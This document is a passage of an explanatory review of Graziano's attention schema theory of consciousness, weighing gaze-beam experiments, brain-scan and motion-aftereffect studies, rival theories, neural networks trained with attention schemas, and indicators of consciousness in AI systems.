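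The criticism matters most for the version with the wall, because that version comes closest to isolating attention. Two groups of 15 people saw the same pictures and differed only in what they believed the man was looking at. The effect was 0.63 degrees in one group and 0.12 degrees in the other. Calculated from the published standard errors, the uncertainty in that difference is about as large as the difference itself, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the belief mattered.

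Guterstam, Wilterson and colleagues (2020), in *Other people's gaze encoded as implied motion in the human brain*, then looked for the beam in brain scans of 32 people. They trained a computer program to tell from brain activity whether a person was watching dots move left or right, then gave it scans of the same people looking at a still picture of a face gazing at a tree. Guessing the direction of gaze would be correct 50 per cent of the time. Using activity in part of the right temporoparietal junction, the program was correct 55.0 per cent of the time, against 47.6 per cent when the face wore a blindfold. In a region on the right side of the brain that specialises in visual motion, the figures were 53.5 and 49.7 per cent.

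Görner and colleagues offered another explanation in a letter to the journal later that year. People who see a face turned towards a tree may expect the person to walk over or reach out, and the activity may represent that expected movement. In *Reply to Görner et al* (2020), Guterstam and Graziano accepted that their results did not exclude this. They thought it less likely, because the picture showed only a head and because their behavioural experiments had linked the effect to what the pictured person was attending to. They also admitted that all their evidence was correlational, and proposed testing whether adding a hidden motion signal to a picture changed people's judgements about attention.

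They soon published such a test. Guterstam and Graziano (2020), in *Visual motion assists in social cognition*, showed people two mirror-image faces on either side of an object and asked which was attending to it more. Some dots in a randomly moving background drifted from one of the faces towards the object, so faintly that almost no one noticed. Across three experiments with 279 people, participants chose that face 52.5 per cent of the time. Each person made 16 choices, so they chose it on average 0.4 times more than the 8 expected by chance.

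The effect is tiny, but the study is better than the earlier ones in two ways. The researchers directly compared these results with three control experiments, which averaged 50.2 per cent, and found a significant difference. One control also bears on Görner's suggestion. When people judged which person would reach for the object first, the dots had no significant effect, though a signal of expected action should have influenced that judgement. The study still suggests only that motion can affect how people judge attention, whereas the brain scans were meant to show the reverse, that seeing someone pay attention produces a motion signal.

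Researchers later returned to that second claim using the motion aftereffect, in which watching movement in one direction makes things seem to drift the other way. In *A motion aftereffect from viewing other people's gaze*, Renet, Randall and Guterstam (2024) found a small shift of this kind (d = 0.39, or 0.39 standard deviations) in 59 people who saw a face looking at a tree. The shift differed significantly from that in people who saw the face looking away. The researchers excluded 45 per cent of participants on average, mostly because they could not do the motion task well enough.

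In *Motion aftereffects from viewing another's gaze are restricted to the line* (2026), Renet, Löfström and colleagues tested five positions on the screen and found a significant effect only along the face's line of sight (d = 0.48). They conclude that the motion signal is confined to roughly that line. But the effect there was 1.36 on their scale, compared with 0.96 just above the line and 0.55 on the line when the face wore a blindfold. Given the reported standard errors, neither difference is significant, so the paper has the problem that Gelman described seven years earlier. Guterstam co-wrote both aftereffect papers, so neither counts as an independent replication.

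### From other people's attention to one's own awareness

If the beam effect is real, and everyone's brain represents other people's gaze as a faint flow, Graziano would have a good example of what his theory needs, a model of attention that is useful, automatic and physically wrong. He would still have to show that people apply a similar model to themselves, and that this model is the source of their belief that they have experiences.

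Graziano's main link is the idea, from his early work with Kastner, that people use the same machinery to model themselves and others. Studies of both find activity in the temporoparietal junction, which gives the idea some support. But the region is large, and its response to awareness had three components in the 2016 scans alone, so activity in roughly the same place is weak evidence for a shared model.

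The beam also differs from the awareness that the attention schema is supposed to explain. People notice their awareness and insist that they have it, but participants didn't know that gaze was affecting their judgements, and nearly all of them denied that anything comes out of the eyes. Graziano's own first principle is that information explains a claim only if it reaches the systems that produce claims, and the information about beams mostly doesn't seem to reach them. A more direct experiment would manipulate the supposed model and test whether people's reports of their own awareness changed.

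Testing the theory against its rivals would also help. The best-known direct comparison, which the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* in 2025, tested the global workspace theory against integrated information theory and did not include Graziano's. Researchers could usefully compare his theory with the global workspace theory in a case where Bob's brain broadcasts information about an apple widely but his attention schema fails to register that he is attending to the apple. Workspace theorists should expect Bob to be aware of the apple, while Graziano should expect him to deny being aware of it.

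## Is modelling attention enough for experience?

Critics can accept Graziano's claim that the brain models its own attention and still doubt that this explains awareness. People's reports of their awareness might come from a model of something other than attention. Even if they do come from a model of attention, that model might not be enough for experience, or for the belief that one has experiences.

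### Why attention?

In his 2020 reply to the commentaries, Graziano says the most common concern about his theory is that consciousness seems to involve much more than attention. On this view, the brain might instead have a schema for memory, decisions or the whole mind. Keith Frankish suggested a response schema, a model of how a person is responding to something. Wolfgang Prinz proposed schemas for other internal processes, as did Panagiotaropoulos, Wang and Dehaene. Thomas Metzinger also wanted a wider self-model.

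Graziano agrees that the brain must model many aspects of itself, and he calls the response schema an excellent idea. Attention is only one part of his account, but he singles it out because he knows of nothing else that varies so closely with awareness. People can be aware of an apple without remembering, imagining or deciding anything, but they are rarely aware of one they aren't attending to at all.

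That answer works well against someone who proposes a memory schema, but less well against Frankish, because attending to the apple also makes Bob ready to reach for it, describe it and remember it. Graziano's attention schema already includes information about these effects, so he and Frankish may be describing much the same model.

The answer is even weaker against global workspace theory, whose leading defenders include Stanislas Dehaene, because information that the brain broadcasts widely also correlates closely with awareness. Graziano's own 2020 definition of i-consciousness included both strengthening signals and broadcasting them. The correlation between attention and awareness therefore supports a model of the brain's selective processing in general, but can't show that attention is the part that matters.

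Graziano's engineering argument doesn't settle this either. If a controller needs a model of what it controls, the brain should also model its memory searches and decisions.

Chalmers makes a different proposal in his paper on the meta-problem. He thinks awareness seems to us to be a model of all perception, whether or not we are attending. His evidence is that people find the idea of unconscious perception odd when they first hear of it. He says they also find the idea of unconscious mental representation in general odd, and so suggests that consciousness is a model of representation.

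Graziano could reply that such a model would usually be wrong, since the brain represents a great deal that people are unaware of. He could also explain why unconscious perception seems odd. If Bob's model covers only what he attends to, he will find no examples of perception without awareness when he introspects, and will naturally assume that there are none. One would therefore expect Chalmers's evidence on either view, but a model of attention would be right more often.

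### Three machines

*Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) reviews 13 theories and sets out criteria that any theory claiming support from data should meet, whether its supporters are realists or illusionists. One criterion concerns systems other than awake humans. According to the blog post *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020), a theory should either apply to such systems or give a strong reason why only humans can be conscious.

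Doerig and colleagues asked which feature of the way humans model attention is crucial, and which other systems have that feature. Without an answer, the theory might count almost anything as conscious. Graziano says that others have put the point more bluntly, saying they could write a few lines of code for a network that uses attention and models it, and asking whether that toy network is conscious.

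According to the blog post, the low mark Doerig and colleagues gave Graziano on this criterion doesn't fit what he has written. In *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* (2021), Doerig and colleagues reported general agreement that a theory must be able to compare conscious with unconscious processing, but controversy over other criteria.

Graziano answers that the toy is not conscious, because an attention schema is not "a magical amulet". He uses imagined machines to explain why. One that models only where its attention is pointing would report only a stream of locations, while one that has no attention but has a self-model depicting an inner essence would claim to be conscious.

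Graziano adds the example of a machine whose rich model of attention depicts its attention as a moray eel darting around the world. Perhaps the machine already needed to represent eels and reused that model to keep track of its attention. It will report that there is an eel outside it, and it won't claim to be conscious.

The examples of the locations and the eel show that a model of attention isn't enough to make something believe it is conscious, and the example of the machine without attention shows that such a model isn't strictly necessary. The belief depends on what the model depicts. Graziano accepts this, and says his theory is not that having an attention schema makes one conscious.

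This reply answers the objection that his theory implies that toys are conscious, but it gives attention a smaller role in the theory. Attention still helps explain why evolution would have produced a self-model of this kind, and it is something real for the model to represent.

Attention is also supposed to explain why the model depicts an inner essence. Graziano's usual explanation is that the model leaves out neurons and competing signals, so what remains sounds ghostly. But the eel model leaves them out too and depicts only an eel, and the model of locations leaves out even more without sounding ghostly. Omitting the mechanics is therefore not enough to make a model depict an inner essence.

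Graziano could say that an eel is a bad model of attention. Bob's attention belongs to him, can turn to his memories and enables him to act, none of which is true of an eel out in the world. A brain that needed to predict its own attention well might have to represent it as a power inside itself. That is plausible, but this further claim about which details are useful for control needs its own evidence.

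In *Understanding Consciousness by Building It*, Graziano and Webb use an imaginary robot to show what an attention schema adds. They first give the robot a visual model of an apple and a language system that can search its models. It can say that there is an apple, but not whether it is aware of the apple. They then add a model of the robot itself, and it can describe its body and its tastes, but not its mental relation to the apple. When they add an attention schema, the robot says that it has a mental possession of the apple, and that this possession is inside the robot but has no physical properties. When they ask whether it is just a machine reading out internal models, it says that it has no internal models.

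Graziano and Webb wrote the contents of the robot's model of attention themselves. The model describes attention as a mental possession, located inside the robot, that empowers it to react. They also acknowledge that one could build a brain to insist on anything, including that it is a cosmic squirrel. The robot shows how a suitable model could lead to a claim of awareness, but not that a system that had to control its attention would arrive at that model.

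### Networks that model attention

Researchers have since built systems with attention schemas. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a small neural network to catch a falling ball with a paddle three pixels wide, which it moves along the bottom row of a 10-by-10 grid. The ball is one black pixel. It starts at a random place in the top row, moves diagonally, and then drops straight down to a random place in the bottom row, taking ten steps in all.

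At each step, every pixel except the ball has a 50 per cent chance of turning black, which makes the ball very hard to find. The spotlight of attention is a square of 3 by 3 pixels without this noise. It starts on the ball, and the network has to learn to keep it there. A second grid, the network's attention schema, shows the network where the spotlight is.

The network gained half a point for each step with the ball in the spotlight and lost half a point for each step without it, so a perfect tracking score was 5. After 150,000 training games it scored about 3.5. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers switched off the second grid. When they trained it without that grid from the start, it reached only about 0.4. These scores are averages over five networks, which differed little.

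Wilterson and Graziano point out that the network could in principle have controlled its attention without the schema, since the clear patch in the noise shows where the spotlight is. They concede that a larger network, or one with more training, might have learned to use this cue. So the experiment shows that a ready-made schema can make attention much easier to control, but not that a system must have one.

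It also leaves open whether a system would develop a schema on its own. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues later studied this in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024). They gave a network a similar task but didn't connect the second grid to the spotlight. The grid contained a black square that the network could move freely.

The network learned to use the square to track its attention. It scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking and 1.73 out of 2 for catching the ball. When the researchers made the square move at random, these scores fell to 0.93 and −0.03. A separate network located the spotlight 60 per cent of the time from the noisy picture alone, and 81 per cent of the time when it also had the square.

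The square gave only partial information about where the spotlight was and did not copy its movements, yet the network did as well as one with an exact, built-in schema. The schema's value also depended on the noise. When every pixel outside the spotlight was black, the spotlight was obvious and the network barely needed the square. Piefke and colleagues trained only one network at each noise level, so the exact pattern is uncertain, but it makes sense that a system gains most from a model of its attention when its input doesn't clearly show where its attention is.

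This helps Graziano by showing that a schema can arise through learning. It also means he has to establish that the brain needs a separate model of its attention. Attention strengthens some signals, and if the brain could read the state of its attention from those signals, it would have less need for such a model.

Neither network has much that resembles a description of awareness. The second grid in Wilterson and Graziano's experiment records where attention is pointing, so the network is almost exactly Graziano's machine that models only locations. Yet they answer yes and no to whether their network is conscious, arguing that it must also have learned what attention does. If someone could extract this information and put it into words, it would describe a thing that moves, can be directed, and makes the ball effectively visible when placed over it.

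They are right that people say similar things about awareness. But in their network this information is only implicit in the strengths of its connections, and nothing reads it out to form a belief or a claim. Graziano's own first principle therefore implies that it can't explain a belief, so the "no" is better supported than the "yes".

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the social side of the theory. They used transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots, which have a built-in mechanism for giving some information more influence. They trained some of the networks to predict their own attention as well as to sort pictures of things such as golf balls and garbage trucks. They then retrained each network to judge whether a record of another network's attention was genuine or scrambled.

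| Which network had an attention schema | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Both | 80.87% |
| Only the one being judged | 70.61% |
| Only the judge | 54.58% |
| Neither | 52.78% |

Guessing would be right half the time. A schema in the judge helped, but it made much more difference when the network whose attention was being judged had one. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network that learns to predict itself becomes more regular, and so easier for others to predict.

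The larger effect may have a simpler explanation. The networks with a schema also had a component that set some of their attention scores to zero, and the researchers used these edited scores as the record of attention. For the other networks, they used unedited scores. Scrambling may be easier to spot in a pattern with many zeros, whether or not the network that made it can predict itself. The schema didn't improve how well the networks sorted pictures, which counts against a general benefit from a more complex network but doesn't rule out this explanation.

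In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together. Their reward rose when they coloured new pixels and fell when both chose the same ones, so each had to predict its partner's choices. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had an attention schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. This supports Graziano's idea that modelling attention helps with cooperation. But the researchers measured only the networks' performance, and the task didn't require a network to represent itself as having experiences.

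### Reports without attention

Buck Shlegeris wrote a program that does roughly the reverse. It makes some humanlike judgements about experience but has no component for attention. Muehlhauser (2017) describes it in *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness*. The program receives and stores colours as numbers from 0 to 255. It answers questions with a theorem prover, software that derives conclusions from a set of axioms, but the prover can access only the differences between the colours.

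The program can therefore report whether the first colour was more like the second or the third. If someone asks whether the fourth colour was number 20, it answers that it doesn't know. Muehlhauser compares this to how people find the redness of red impossible to put into words. The program also concludes that another agent's colours might be systematically swapped with its own, and that it can be wrong about the world but not about its own experience.

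Chalmers finds these reports structurally similar to human ones in certain respects, though he says the system is very simple. The reports suggest that some of our intuitions about experience could come from a loss of information unrelated to attention. That fits Graziano's general principles but doesn't support his hypothesis about attention.

The program has the same weakness as the imaginary robot, since its authors supplied the axioms. It also lacks the step that matters most in the dispute between Chalmers and Graziano. Shlegeris notes that he couldn't directly express Armstrong's move from not seeming physical to seeming non-physical. The program therefore represents colours as hard to describe, but not as non-physical. Muehlhauser did not think it came close to deserving moral concern. He and Shlegeris stopped the project because further progress would take more work than Muehlhauser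 had expected.

### Chatbots and dogs

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took a more cautious approach to other systems in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and in a journal version two years later. They listed indicators from several scientific theories. A system that has more of them is a better candidate for consciousness, but no single indicator is enough to settle whether it is conscious. The indicator they took from Graziano's theory is a predictive model that represents the current state of attention and enables the system to control it.

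This indicator covers Graziano's hypothesis about control but omits what he considers essential, the information that depicts a system as having experience. A network that catches balls might come close to meeting the indicator, while his machine without attention would not meet it. The indicator is therefore reasonable as one item on a list but would be a poor test by itself.

A chatbot can claim to be conscious after training on the writings of people who make that claim. Graziano's first principle implies that the chatbot contains the information behind its words, but this could be information about how people talk. He requires an automatic self-model, which the system consults rather than makes up as it goes along. The claim alone can't show that a chatbot has one. Its use of transformer attention can't show this either, because Farrell and colleagues' comparison networks also used transformer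 attention but had no attention schema. Researchers would have to look for the self-model inside the system.

Seth, Block and Tononi argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI made of silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes (reported in Fleming 2026, *Unconscious by default?*). If they are right, this is a problem for Graziano's theory, but equally for every other theory that explains consciousness by what a system does.

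Animals can't make claims. Daniel Dennett suggested in his commentary that humans need an attention schema but dogs do not. Graziano replied that an animal without one would be at the mercy of every new thing that caught its attention, just as an animal without a body schema would flail about. He thinks animals with an attention schema "know" about a subjective experience inside them the way they know about their bodies, although they may be unable to reflect on it. He agrees with Dennett that beliefs about ghosts and souls are probably unique to humans, but regards them as elaborations of a model that people share with other animals.

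Graziano's machine that models only locations weakens this argument, because its model may help it control its attention but contains no information about experience. A dog may need only this kind of model to keep its attention on a ball. The dog's skill is evidence that it has some model of attention, but not that the model depicts an inner experience. Dennett could therefore accept that the dog has an attention schema and still deny that it has anything like the human belief in consciousness.
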